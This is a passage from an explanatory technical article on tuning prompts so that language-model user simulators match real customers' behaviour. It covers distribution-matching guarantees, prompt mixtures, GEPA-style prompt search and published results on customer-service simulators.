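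Coverage also depends on the number of conversations. In the retail domain, the tuned simulator reached .602, close to the .614 for real customers. This comparison favours the simulator because each task had ten simulated customers and only three real ones, and a larger group is more likely to include a close neighbour for any given person.

### Matching a population and predicting a person

All these scores compare one group with another. Predicting what a particular customer will write next is a different task, and the best method for one can be bad for the other. Suppose 70% of customers accept the assistant's first offer, 30% refuse, and nothing known about them reveals who will refuse. Predicting "accept" for everybody is right 70% of the time but produces a population in which nobody refuses. Drawing each answer at random with the human probabilities gives the right population but predicts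 individual answers correctly only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, measured individual accuracy and the population match as they gave models more facts about each survey respondent. The two moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps they list. On a question about immigration, a large Qwen model's accuracy rose by about 9% when it received a quarter of the available facts instead of an eighth. But the share of people for whom it predicted "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the human figure of 31%, and total variation rose from about 0.20 to 0.22.

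Simulated answers can match a population's distribution even when they contain no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among respondents leaves the overall distribution unchanged, even though the answers are now matched to the wrong people. Their "digital twins", models given a long record of a real person's answers, often reproduced average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 133 survey questions. The models' average answers tracked the human averages fairly well, with a correlation of .774, but the models predicted poorly how individuals differed from the average. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a correlation of only about .20 between twins and their humans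 on new questions.

A shop testing an assistant usually needs only a population match, because it wants to know how often the assistant will fail across its customers. A population match is not enough to predict how a particular customer will react to an offer.

### What matching averages guarantees

Matching averages has an obvious weakness, as prompt A shows, but it does come with a real guarantee. Put the human averages of all the features in a list μ_human and the simulated averages in a list μ_sim. Let ε be the distance between the two lists, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Now take any quantity that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. The human and simulated averages of that quantity differ by w · (μ_human − μ_sim), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the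 length of the weight list times the length of the list of gaps:

|w · μ_human − w · μ_sim| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_human − μ_sim‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The last step assumes that ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is at most 1.

Suppose the simulated customers ask questions in 3 percentage points too many of their turns and use polite phrases in 4 points too many. Then ε is 5 points. A measure that weights questions by 0.6 and polite phrases by 0.8 will be off by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 points, the worst case. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the two errors cancel. The shop doesn't need to know the weights in advance, because the 5-point limit holds for all of them.

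The argument comes from robotics. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn a task such as driving by watching an expert, because they couldn't write down exactly how a good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. They assumed that the driver's unknown goal was a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, a program whose feature averages come within ε of the expert's performs within ε of the expert by the expert's own standard, even if it never learns the weights. If the goal isn't quite a weighted sum, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the mismatch. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the guarantee in much the same form.

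Their algorithm also has a step that many prompt searches lack. In each round, it finds the weights on which the expert beats all the program's earlier strategies by the widest margin, then trains a new strategy to do well on them. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights as a classifier that is retrained each round to distinguish the expert from every strategy so far. A fixed classifier that misclassifies a stereotype as human in round 10 will still do so in round 70.

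Abbeel and Ng also used mixtures. If a program picks one of several strategies at random before each run, its average for each feature is the mean of the strategies' averages, weighted by the probability of picking each strategy. For k features, a mixture of k + 1 strategies can therefore reach any set of averages that a larger mixture could. The same applies to prompts, so with 19 features, a mixture of 20 or fewer prompts in the right proportions is enough to match the human averages exactly, provided that those averages lie within the range that the available prompts span.

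The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the features are scaled correctly. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that a program can match the feature averages to within ε and still perform far worse than the expert if the scaling is wrong. For example, a gap of 0.01 in one feature's average becomes a gap of 1 in the quantity of interest if that quantity gives the feature a weight of 100. The second assumption, that the quantity is a weighted sum of the features, is harder to meet when testing an assistant. The assistant's failure rate probably depends on combinations, such as a customer who is terse and also forgets to give an order number, and averages of separate features don't determine how often the two occur together.

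### What a small KL divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence gives a guarantee about events as well as averages. Pinsker's inequality says that

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

when KL is in nats, and it holds for both forward and backward KL. A KL of 0.08 gives √0.04, so the total variation is at most 0.2. Suppose the measured variable is words per message and 40% of human messages have fewer than ten words. The simulated share must then be between 20% and 60%. The same margin of 20 points applies to every other event that depends only on message length, including events that nobody thought to check.

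The bound is often loose. In the earlier example with complaints, a forward KL of 0.147 allows a total variation of up to 0.27, but the true value was 0.10. To guarantee that every share is within one percentage point, KL would have to be no more than 0.0002. Sampling error makes a KL that small nearly impossible to establish in a study of ordinary size.

The guarantee also covers only the variable used to compute the KL. A KL of 0.08 on message length doesn't limit how far apart the complaint rates can be. Computing the KL on the joint distribution of length and complaints would extend the guarantee to both, but this joint KL can't be lower than the KL for length alone, and it may be much higher.

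### When a good score hides a difference

A simulation can match the human data on each feature separately and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose half of the shop's customers are terse, and the same half leave out their order number. In the simulation, half are also terse and half leave out the number, but the two traits are independent, so only a quarter of simulated customers have both. The KL divergence on each feature is zero. But if the assistant fails exactly when a customer has both traits, it will fail with 50% of real customers and 25% of simulated ones.

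Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found a large gap between matching single answers and matching sets of related answers in a survey that asked teachers how confident they were in their work. They tested two fine-tuned simulators on countries that were not in the training data. One answered each question separately, and the other also learned which answers go together. Both had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of .012 on single questions. On sets of related answers, the first had a divergence of .150 and the second .013. The study retrained models rather than tuning prompts, but a prompt search that scores each feature separately cannot detect this difference either.

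Simulated publics often seem to fail to reproduce the correlations between people's answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies that found this, including one where models answered "too consistently". A method can score well on distributions even if it produces no correlations at all. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), drawing each answer independently from the human frequencies is the strongest baseline on distributions and the weakest on correlations.

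One remedy is to compare correlations too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) computes the correlation between every pair of questions, once for people and once for the model, and compares the two sets. With 19 features there are 171 pairs, and estimating their correlations takes much more human data than estimating 19 averages. Pairwise correlations also leave out combinations of three or more features.

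The overall rate of a behaviour can also be right when its timing is wrong. Real customers might object in 5% of turns, nearly always just after the assistant has made a mistake. Simulated customers might object equally often but at random, so that they sometimes object to correct answers and ignore real mistakes. The objection rates would match, but the simulation would be almost no use for studying how the assistant recovers from its errors. A better feature would compare the share of mistakes that draw an objection with the share of correct answers that do.

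*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compares simulated and real office days both person by person and with everyone pooled. Pooling made the simulations look better on all 13 measures. It lowered the divergence by .020 for how people divided their time between activities and by .069 for how they moved from one activity to the next. A simulated office can therefore have a realistic average day even when its individual workers have unrealistic routines.

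Finally, identical behaviour can have different causes. The prompts "You are in a hurry" and "You are typing on a phone with one thumb" might both produce nine-word messages with few pleasantries. But if the assistant offers buttons to tap instead of questions to answer, the phone user might go through ten of them, while the customer in a hurry gives up after three. The shop can't tell which prompt has the right cause by collecting more data from the old assistant.

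The same behaviour can be optimal for many different goals, a problem known as non-identifiability. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell published in 2000, describes the whole set of goals for which an observed way of acting is optimal. The set always includes a goal that values every outcome equally, because any behaviour is optimal under that goal. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't depend on finding the true goal, but it compares the program with the expert in the same environment and doesn't cover what happens if that environment changes.

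### Changing as little as possible

Many distributions of text have the right feature averages, so a method needs a way to choose between them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* kept Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and added the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the matching distribution that assumes the least beyond the match itself. For a language model, the natural version of this rule is to choose the matching distribution that stays closest to what the model already does.

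Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, did this for GPT-2. They could require, for instance, that every text be about sports and that half of the texts mention a female character. Earlier methods had trained models to maximise a reward and often ended up with incoherent text, which researchers commonly blamed on drifting too far from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues instead looked for the distribution p that meets the requirements and has the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution a. When the requirements are averages like the 50%, the solution has a simple form:

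p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …)

Here f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on are the features of text x, and the λs are numbers chosen so that the features' averages match their targets. The extra factor depends only on the features, so two texts with the same feature values keep the same relative probability as before.

Suppose the shop's untuned simulator asks a clarifying question in 31% of turns and the target is 12%. The minimum-change solution makes every turn with a question 0.39 times as likely as before and every other turn 1.28 times as likely. The mix of topics, moods and spelling mistakes stays the same within each group. If polite turns are more likely to contain questions, politeness will fall a little too, but nothing changes beyond what the target requires.

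The minimum-change solution has a KL divergence of 0.10 nats from the original. For any other way of reaching 12%, the divergence from the original is 0.10 nats plus its divergence from the minimum-change solution, and that extra amount is avoidable.

Khalifa and colleagues had to train the model's weights to approximate the solution, but Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) left them unchanged in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*. Their method generates several continuations and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on features such as repetition and coherence. They also proved that if the averages of these features exactly match the true human averages, the new distribution predicts human text better than the original, by an amount equal to the size of the change. In the shop's case, the average log probability of a real customer's turn would rise by 0.10 nats.

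Prompt search has no such restraint. The shop could also reach 12% by telling its simulated customers that they are in a hurry, which might make them ruder, vaguer and quicker to leave. If the score includes only clarifying questions, it doesn't penalise these side effects, so the search could produce a prompt that matches the 12% but predicts real customers' messages worse than before. The coverage score in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* does penalise simulated customers who differ from real ones, but only in the 19 features it measures.

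Minimum-change methods have their own drawbacks. Picking from several continuations multiplies the amount of text the model has to generate, and it can only favour text the model already produces. If a simulator never produces a five-word message, reweighting can't create one, whereas a prompt can include an instruction to write one. Huang and colleagues use the same principle to combine their two models, with 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated respondent, and they have to accept the nearest achievable match when those questionnaires don't contain the necessary answers.

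A shop that prefers prompt search can still check for side effects by measuring some unscored features before and after tuning. If clarifying questions fall from 31% to 12% and the share of customers who leave early doubles, the new prompt has changed more of the model's behaviour than it needed to.

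## Searching for a better prompt

A score can rank candidate prompts but not generate new ones. Search methods differ mainly in what they change. Some adjust how much each prompt in a fixed set is used, or a few numbers in a template. Others rewrite the whole prompt, or a program that writes prompts.

### Why gradient descent doesn't apply directly

Developers train a model's weights by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the error would change if each weight became slightly larger, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. You can't change a prompt in such small steps, because no wording lies one per cent of the way from "ask rarely" to "ask often". Prompts also vary in length, so there is no fixed list of numbers to adjust.

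The score is also a problem because it comes from sampled text. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of "Which" as a first word from 6% to 6.1%, nearly every sampled reply stays the same, so the measured share of questions does too. Detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of replies.

People who have the model's weights can get round some of this. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a program can compute gradients for those numbers. AutoPrompt, an early method, used the gradients to decide which tokens to try. Other methods tune the numbers directly, which produces a "soft prompt" that nobody can read. But companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide gradients, so most prompt searches treat the model as a black box that takes in a prompt and returns text.

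### Mixing a fixed set of prompts

The simplest search leaves the wording alone. It starts with a library of prompts and a human distribution, and it produces a share for each prompt. The researcher first runs each prompt θ many times to estimate its distribution of behaviour, P̂_θ. *General Social Agents* then chooses the shares w_θ by solving

minimise d(P, Σ w_θ P̂_θ), with every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

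where P is the human distribution and d is a distance such as KL divergence.

Take an invented dictator game in which players divide $10 and the library has only two prompts.

| | Gives nothing | Gives $1 to $4 | Gives $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| "You are selfish" | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| "You are fair" | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Mixture: 39% selfish, 61% fair | 31% | 26% | 43% |

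If w is the selfish share, the mixture gives nothing with probability 0.8w, a little with probability 0.3 − 0.1w, and half with probability 0.7 − 0.7w. The sum of the squared gaps from the human figures is smallest when w is about 0.39. Total variation is then 0.04, compared with 0.50 for the selfish prompt alone and 0.30 for the fair one. The two prompts in the library can't close the remaining gap, because including any selfish players pushes the share who give a little below 30%. A closer match needs a third prompt, perhaps for someone who keeps most of the money but feels bad about giving nothing.

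Mixing takes little compute, because trying new shares requires no further runs of the target model. The shares are also continuous, so gradient descent works on them. For common distances such as KL divergence, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

Fitted weights don't always add much. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) fitted weights for ten personality prompts to human answers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best weights found so far. When people had six possible answers, the fitted weights matched their distribution only slightly better than equal weights did, so most of the benefit probably came from having ten different prompts.

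Shares can also come from outside the data. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) takes them from research on how many people hold each of ten values, such as power or hedonism, as their dominant value. In one version, the model without a value prompt represents everybody else. Taking the shares from outside research avoids fitting them to noise, but it assumes that a model told to value power behaves like the people who do. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) lets the shares depend on the context, so impatient customers, for example, could be more common in chats about late deliveries.

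Like reweighted text, a mixture can't contain behaviour that its components lack. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reweighted simulated respondents to match the published statistics of 63 studies. The simulated respondents often gave no extreme answers, so reweighting alone couldn't reproduce the human variance. The paper then changed as few answers as possible to make the statistics match, but the changed answers were no longer the model's predictions.

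### Why one prompt often can't reproduce a population

A single prompt produces varied text, but it gives every simulated person the same tendencies. Suppose one prompt makes customers ask a clarifying question in 12% of their turns, each turn independently of the others. In conversations of ten turns, fewer than 0.5% of customers will ask in at least half of them. Now suppose 80% of customers get a prompt with a 5% rate and 20% get a prompt with a 40% rate. The average is still 12%, but about 7% of customers will ask in at least half of their turns. If those customers are the ones who expose the assistant's weaknesses, simulations that use the single prompt will almost never include them.

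The mixture works because the program picks a prompt once per customer and keeps it for the whole conversation. Raising the temperature makes each word more random but doesn't give a customer a lasting personality. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* warns that responses still tend to be similar when temperature is the only source of variety. A single prompt could tell the model to invent a personality at random, but the share of each personality would depend on the model's tendencies rather than the human data.

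### Tuning numbers in a template

A template turns part of the prompt into numbers that a program can adjust. For example, a template in *General Social Agents* begins "You weigh your own payoff with weight {φ₁}" and has a second number for how much the player dislikes ending up with less than others. The search repeatedly fills in values, runs the target model, scores the output against the human data and picks new values. It then returns the values that scored best. The search can use any method that works without gradients, such as an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best settings and tries random variations of them.

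The invented shop might use "Your patience is {p} out of 100". If values of 20, 50 and 80 give question rates of 5%, 9% and 16%, the target of 12% probably lies between 50 and 80, and 63 is a sensible next try. This takes more compute than adjusting shares, because every new value needs fresh runs of the target model. The model may also not treat the numbers as a scale. For example, it might behave the same at 60 and 70, then become extremely patient at 75. The shop should plot the results for a few values before using an optimiser to choose one.

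The two methods combine easily, because different simulated people can have different numbers in the same template. Both limit the search to ideas the researcher chose in advance. That makes the result easier to interpret, but the search can't find a behaviour that nobody thought to include.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Methods that rewrite the text have no such limit. The early ones differed in what the optimiser model received. APE (2022) sampled many instructions from a language model and kept the best, while OPRO (2023) also gave the model earlier prompts and their scores. ProTeGi (2023) had the model criticise specific mistakes and revise the prompt to fix them. TextGrad (2024) passed written criticism back through systems with several steps, much as backpropagation passes gradients.

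A widely used successor is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), designed for tasks where each example gets its own score (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025).

1. Divide the selection set into feedback examples and validation examples. Score the starting prompt on all the validation examples and put it in a pool.
2. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch, which is a small random batch of feedback examples. Agrawal and colleagues used three. Keep the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
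4. Give all of this to the optimiser model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. GEPA's developers call this step reflection.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. Run a revision that passes this test on all the validation examples and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

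"Pareto" refers to how the parent prompt is chosen in step 2. Suppose the shop has three prompts in its pool and scores each one out of 100 on four kinds of conversation.

| Prompt | Returns | Lost parcels | Wrong size | Refunds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 90 | 45 | 56 |
| R | 80 | 70 | 35 | 45 | 58 |

A greedy search would revise P every time. GEPA keeps every prompt that is best on at least one example, drops any that another prompt beats on every example, and chooses among the remaining prompts in proportion to the number of examples each is best on. It would choose P three times in four and Q once in four. It would never choose R, although R's average is higher than Q's, because P is better than R on every example. Q contains some instruction that works for wrong sizes, and a revision might keep that instruction and fix the rest.

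In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison on four tasks with a small Qwen model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. The search that always revised the best prompt tended to find one improvement early, then use the rest of its budget without finding a better one.

The three-example test in step 5 is a weak filter. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that a revision can fix the mistakes in its minibatch and still do worse than its parent on the full validation set. Choosing the whole minibatch to target the parent's weaknesses produced better prompts early in the search, but not consistently by the end. Replacing at most one of the three examples this way worked better and raised average validation scores across six benchmarks.

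This filter is even weaker when the goal is to match human data. Three ten-turn conversations give only 30 turns, so if a prompt's true question rate is 12%, the measured rate will typically fall between 6% and 18%. A revision that moves the true rate two percentage points closer to the target would pass or fail largely by luck. A search that matches rates therefore needs bigger batches, which is one reason *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses dozens of conversations for each candidate.

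GEPA also needs a score for every example, but a rate such as 12% can only be measured across many conversations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead uses GEPA to tune a prompt for predicting what a real software developer wrote next, given the conversation so far, so each prediction can be scored against a real message. However, predicting individuals can conflict with matching a population. The researchers tune only one prompt, about how developers react in general, and get variety by combining it with many user profiles.

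The shop could instead treat each feature as a separate example. If one prompt scored best on message length and another on complaints, the Pareto rule would keep both.

### What the optimiser model sees

A score alone gives an optimiser model very little information about how to improve a prompt. A score of 81, for example, doesn't show whether the simulated customers asked too many questions or too few. Adding that they asked questions in 31% of turns, compared with 12% for people, shows which behaviour to change, in which direction and roughly by how much. Transcripts then show where the extra questions occur.

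*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* supplies most of this through a second language model. That model receives the average scores and excerpts from the most and least human-like conversations. Each excerpt comes with the customer's persona instructions and its 19 feature values. The model then writes a critique of up to 300 words, which the optimiser model uses to make its next revision.

Describing a gap to an optimiser model also suggests the crudest way to close it. If told that human messages are shorter and less formal, the model can write "use lowercase and shorthand", which immediately improves the scores. But a real customer may type that way because they are on a bus, which would affect much else, such as whether they have the order number to hand. The rule copies only what the program measures. It also applies to every simulated customer given the prompt, so using a single prompt replaces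 a population of overly formal customers with one that never uses capital letters.

Some of these rules may come as much from the researchers as from the data. The instructions for the critique list possible weaknesses, including a lack of typos and messages longer than people would type. An optimiser model that reads the resulting critique could recommend sloppy typing even if the human customers in the reference data typed carefully. A bad enough mistake would show up in the scores, but only if it affected the features they include.

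*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), which simulates people who see online adverts, tries to limit this in the optimiser's instructions. The optimiser model may change only what the bad cases support, must preserve what already works, and should avoid "adding rules without evidence". This advice is sensible, but a model can follow it and still write a literal rule, because a gap in the numbers is some evidence.

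### Evolving a program that writes prompts

The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* revises a program that takes a task, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and returns instructions for five to ten different customers.

The program contains a list of behaviours, each with a description of how a customer acts with it and without it. The starting list had four: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. A language model first proposes all the customers together, which helps it vary them, and decides which behaviours each one has. It then writes 150 to 250 words of instructions for each customer. After the simulated conversations, the optimiser model can edit any part of the program, including the list of behaviours and the wording of the requests. Starting with only cooperative behaviours, such as patience and trust, led to similar final scores, so the search doesn't seem to depend heavily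 on the starting list.

Scored programs go into a MAP-Elites archive, a grid with human-likeness along one side and coverage along the other. Each cell keeps only the program with the best combined score. For example, one program might generate convincing customers who are all alike, scoring 0.8 for human-likeness and 0.2 for coverage, while another generates varied but less convincing ones, scoring 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, both have a combined score of 0.5, and a search that kept a single winner would discard one. The archive keeps both in separate cells, so later revisions can build on either.

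The grid preserves less variety than it might seem to, because its cells record scores and not styles of customer. Two programs with very different customers but similar scores therefore compete for the same cell. The search also divides its programs among five "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, which gives unusual programs a little more time to develop.

At first, each program writes five customers per task, and the score mainly rewards human-likeness. The number then rises to eight and then ten, and coverage counts for more. This order makes sense because five customers can't span much of the human range, however good the program is.

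A program like this produces a mixture of new prompts for each task. But because coverage doesn't depend on how common each kind of customer is, the score does little to stop the program from making three customers in ten furious when the real figure is one in fifty. Fitting each customer's share of the mixture to human data after the program has written the customers, as in the dictator game, would be an easy way to correct this.

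### Bayesian search over traits of the prompt

Bayesian optimisation is designed for searches where each evaluation is so slow or expensive that only a few dozen are practical. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next evaluation. However, it normally needs a short list of numbers to search over, which a prompt doesn't have.

*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create that list. The method, ReElicit, begins with five scored prompts. The model reads them and proposes a few traits that might explain the scores, such as how strictly a prompt controls the format of the answer. These traits describe the prompt itself, not the text it produces. The model then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each trait without seeing the scores, so that it can't simply give high ratings to the prompts that scored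 well. After several attempts, the method keeps the set of traits that best predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit.

Next, a Gaussian process estimates the score for every combination of trait values and the uncertainty of each estimate. The search picks five combinations whose estimates are either promising or highly uncertain. The language model writes a prompt for each, rates it, and revises it if the ratings miss the target. The five new prompts are then evaluated, and the cycle starts again with a new choice of traits.

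Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the score can suffer from relying on the traits. If a prompt is within δ of the best possible score according to the traits, its true score is within δ + 2BLη of the best. η is the largest error in the trait ratings compared with an ideal set of traits, while B and L limit how sharply the score can change as the traits change. Nobody can measure η in practice, so the bound can't be used to guarantee that a particular prompt is close to the best. But it does explain why choosing the traits again as results come in could help.

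ReElicit had the best overall results of the five methods compared on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks, with a budget of 30 evaluations per task. Each method received only one number per prompt, as a company might if it were measuring customer satisfaction in a live trial. A shop that simulates its customers also has the transcripts and the feature gaps, and a search that ignored them would leave out the most useful part of the data.

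### When the search is worth it

Nearly all the evidence on how well these optimisers work comes from tasks with right answers. Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2025 that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. The average was 59.1 with TextGrad and 58.7 with MIPROv2, which tunes instructions and worked examples together.

Later results are more mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer models. On maths problems, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the other. Neither improved on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several articles, and for one model the search returned the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had found some of their biggest gains on HotpotQA, probably because their system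 had to write its own search queries, which a better prompt could improve. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the articles instead.

The starting prompt matters for the same reason. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser could improve on a carefully written starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that GEPA kept adding minor rules to prompts that were already good, which made them longer but no more accurate. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 70.0% and beat every optimiser of this kind in the comparison. It is therefore worth spending an afternoon writing a decent prompt by hand before starting a search.

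Untuned simulated customers write messages about six times as long as real ones. That fault is easy to describe to an optimiser model, so the first few rounds should help a lot. Progress will be harder once the obvious faults are gone. *p1* (2026) describes the difficulty as the variance in true scores between prompts divided by the variance in the measured score due to chance. Suppose the shop measures question rates on 200 turns, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the candidates' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio is 4.7, and the search can separate good prompts from bad. When that standard deviation has shrunk to 1 point, the ratio is 0.19 and the ranking is mostly noise.

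A more diverse set of tasks can shrink this ratio too. A prompt that helps with one task may hurt another, and averaging over both makes all prompts look equally good. *p1* found that prompt optimisation worked better on homogeneous data. For simulated users, this suggests tuning separate prompts for returns and complaints instead of one prompt for everything.

### What a search costs and how much the results vary

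GEPA is cheap and needs far fewer runs than retraining. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 in total on their six GPT-4.1 mini searches. With the Qwen model, each search used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the target model as GEPA.

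Each run takes longer in a search for user simulators, because it is a whole conversation between two models. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* ran up to 30 conversations at a time but evaluated candidates one after another, allowing up to an hour for each. At that limit, 70 rounds would take almost three days.

GEPA uses most of its runs to validate prompts rather than to learn how to improve them. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) therefore built a pool of 100 prompts using only the small acceptance test, then validated 20 of them. They tried choosing the 20 at random and using a small neural network as a guide. One of these two methods came first in seven of ten comparisons, which also included GEPA with 30 validations. Neither was consistently better than the other, so the savings seem to come mainly from validating fewer prompts.

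Two searches with identical settings can end with different prompts and noticeably different results, because chance affects the minibatches, the choice of parent and the optimiser model's wording. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) repeated GEPA searches on four tasks with two models, usually three times each, and the standard deviation of the test scores ranged from 0.8 to 5.1 points. Some versions of an optional step that merges two prompts scored very badly in single runs, but when the researchers repeated those runs, the scores came within a few points of normal.

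Some optimisers give more consistent results. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) ran MIPROv2 and another optimiser, SIMBA, three times each, and their scores mostly varied by less than 2%. But when SIMBA started from a paraphrase of the original instruction, it barely improved on the untuned model, so consistent scores across runs don't rule out sensitivity to the starting prompt.

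If the spread between searches is three or four points, one search per method isn't enough to show that a new scoring formula or optimiser is two points better than the old one. Three searches of each would give a rough idea of the spread, but would take three times the compute. For a simulator, comparing the winning prompts is also useful. If one search ends with customers in a hurry and another with customers who distrust the assistant, and both score equally well, we can't tell from the human data which kind of customer the shop really has.

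## How close tuned prompts come to human behaviour

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports the most detailed test of a tuned simulator. Its method, Persona Policies, is the evolving program described above that writes instructions for up to ten different customers per task. The researchers ran it on retail and airline customer service, programming tasks, and general conversations from WildChat. In each case they compared the tuned simulator with real people, the standard simulator, and two simpler ways of inventing personas.

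### Customer service

On 40 retail tasks that the search had not used, tuning closed about four-fifths of the gap between customers simulated by Qwen3-Next and real ones. The classifier gave untuned customers an average probability of 0.107 of being human, tuned ones 0.784 and real ones 0.953. The overall average of the researchers' alignment percentage, which compares average feature values in four areas of behaviour, rose from 35.1% to 76.5%, against 87.8% for real customers.

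| Area of behaviour | Untuned | Tuned | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 24.0% | 69.6% | 84.3% |
| Giving information | 57.5% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| Doubts, questions and objections | 35.7% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Reacting to errors | 23.3% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the search. Asking a language model for ten different personas gave an average alignment of 37.2%, and the program scored 39.8% before it evolved. On retail and airline tasks together, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, these two methods lowered alignment from 57.1% to 48.9% and 51.2% respectively, while the evolved program raised it to 74.5%. Personas invented without human data can easily make a model's behaviour less like that of real customers.

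The gain also depended on the model. On retail, the evolved program raised alignment from 50.8% to 68.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 47.2% to 74.7% with GPT-5.4 mini.

The averages came closer to human values than the distributions did. Simulated customers with tuned prompts used polite phrases at a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for real customers, but the two distributions overlapped by only 69%. Tuning overshot on some features, such as the length of the opening message. Real customers wrote about 20 words, while simulated customers wrote 72 before tuning and 13 after. The overlap with the human distribution after tuning was 53%.

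The classifier and the alignment percentage use the same 19 features that guided the search, so they can't detect differences that those features don't measure. The results still show that the tuned behaviour carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

### Where the score and the behaviour disagree

The other tasks gave less consistent results.

| Tasks and simulator model | Classifier: untuned | Tuned | People | Alignment: untuned | Tuned | People |
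|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-Next | 0.107 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 35.1% | 76.5% | 87.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-Next | 0.128 | 0.761 | 0.962 | 41.1% | 72.4% | 88.0% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.307 | 0.825 | 0.929 | 41.8% | 60.2% | 75.9% |
| WildChat, Qwen3-Next | 0.073 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 37.3% | 49.7% | 81.4% |

On WildChat, the classifier rated simulated users with tuned prompts as highly as real users, but tuning closed only 28% of the gap in alignment. Scores rose from 33.6% to 62.8% for communication style and from 15.9% to 44.2% for reactions to errors. The way simulated users gave information became less human, with the score falling from 62.9% to 56.4%. Clarification fell from 36.7% to 35.2%, a change within the reported spread, and remained far below the 86.0% that real users scored.

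The classifier had learned only to tell people from the untuned simulator, and message length alone may be enough to do much of that. In the retail classifier for DeepSeek-V3.1, three features that describe length (the share of very short messages, the average length and how much it varies) account for 66% of the total feature importance. Objections and emotional language aren't among the top ten features. If the WildChat classifier works similarly, a simulator can get a nearly perfect score by sending short messages of varying length, regardless of how it handles a confusing answer.

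Once the classifier score had reached the human level, it could no longer guide the search towards the remaining differences. The coverage score was still lower for tuned users (0.533) than for people (0.700).

The features suit some tasks better than others. They come from research on customer service, and two of them measure how customers give identifiers such as order numbers and flight dates, which hardly matter when someone wants help with a poem. This mismatch doesn't explain away the low alignment on WildChat, because real users scored 81.4% on the same features.

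In the programming comparison, the real developers were working with coding agents on their own projects, while the simulated ones had short benchmark tasks. The tuned simulated users reached 58.1% on giving information, compared with 92.9% for people, and the different tasks may explain some of that gap.

### What the tuned customers are like

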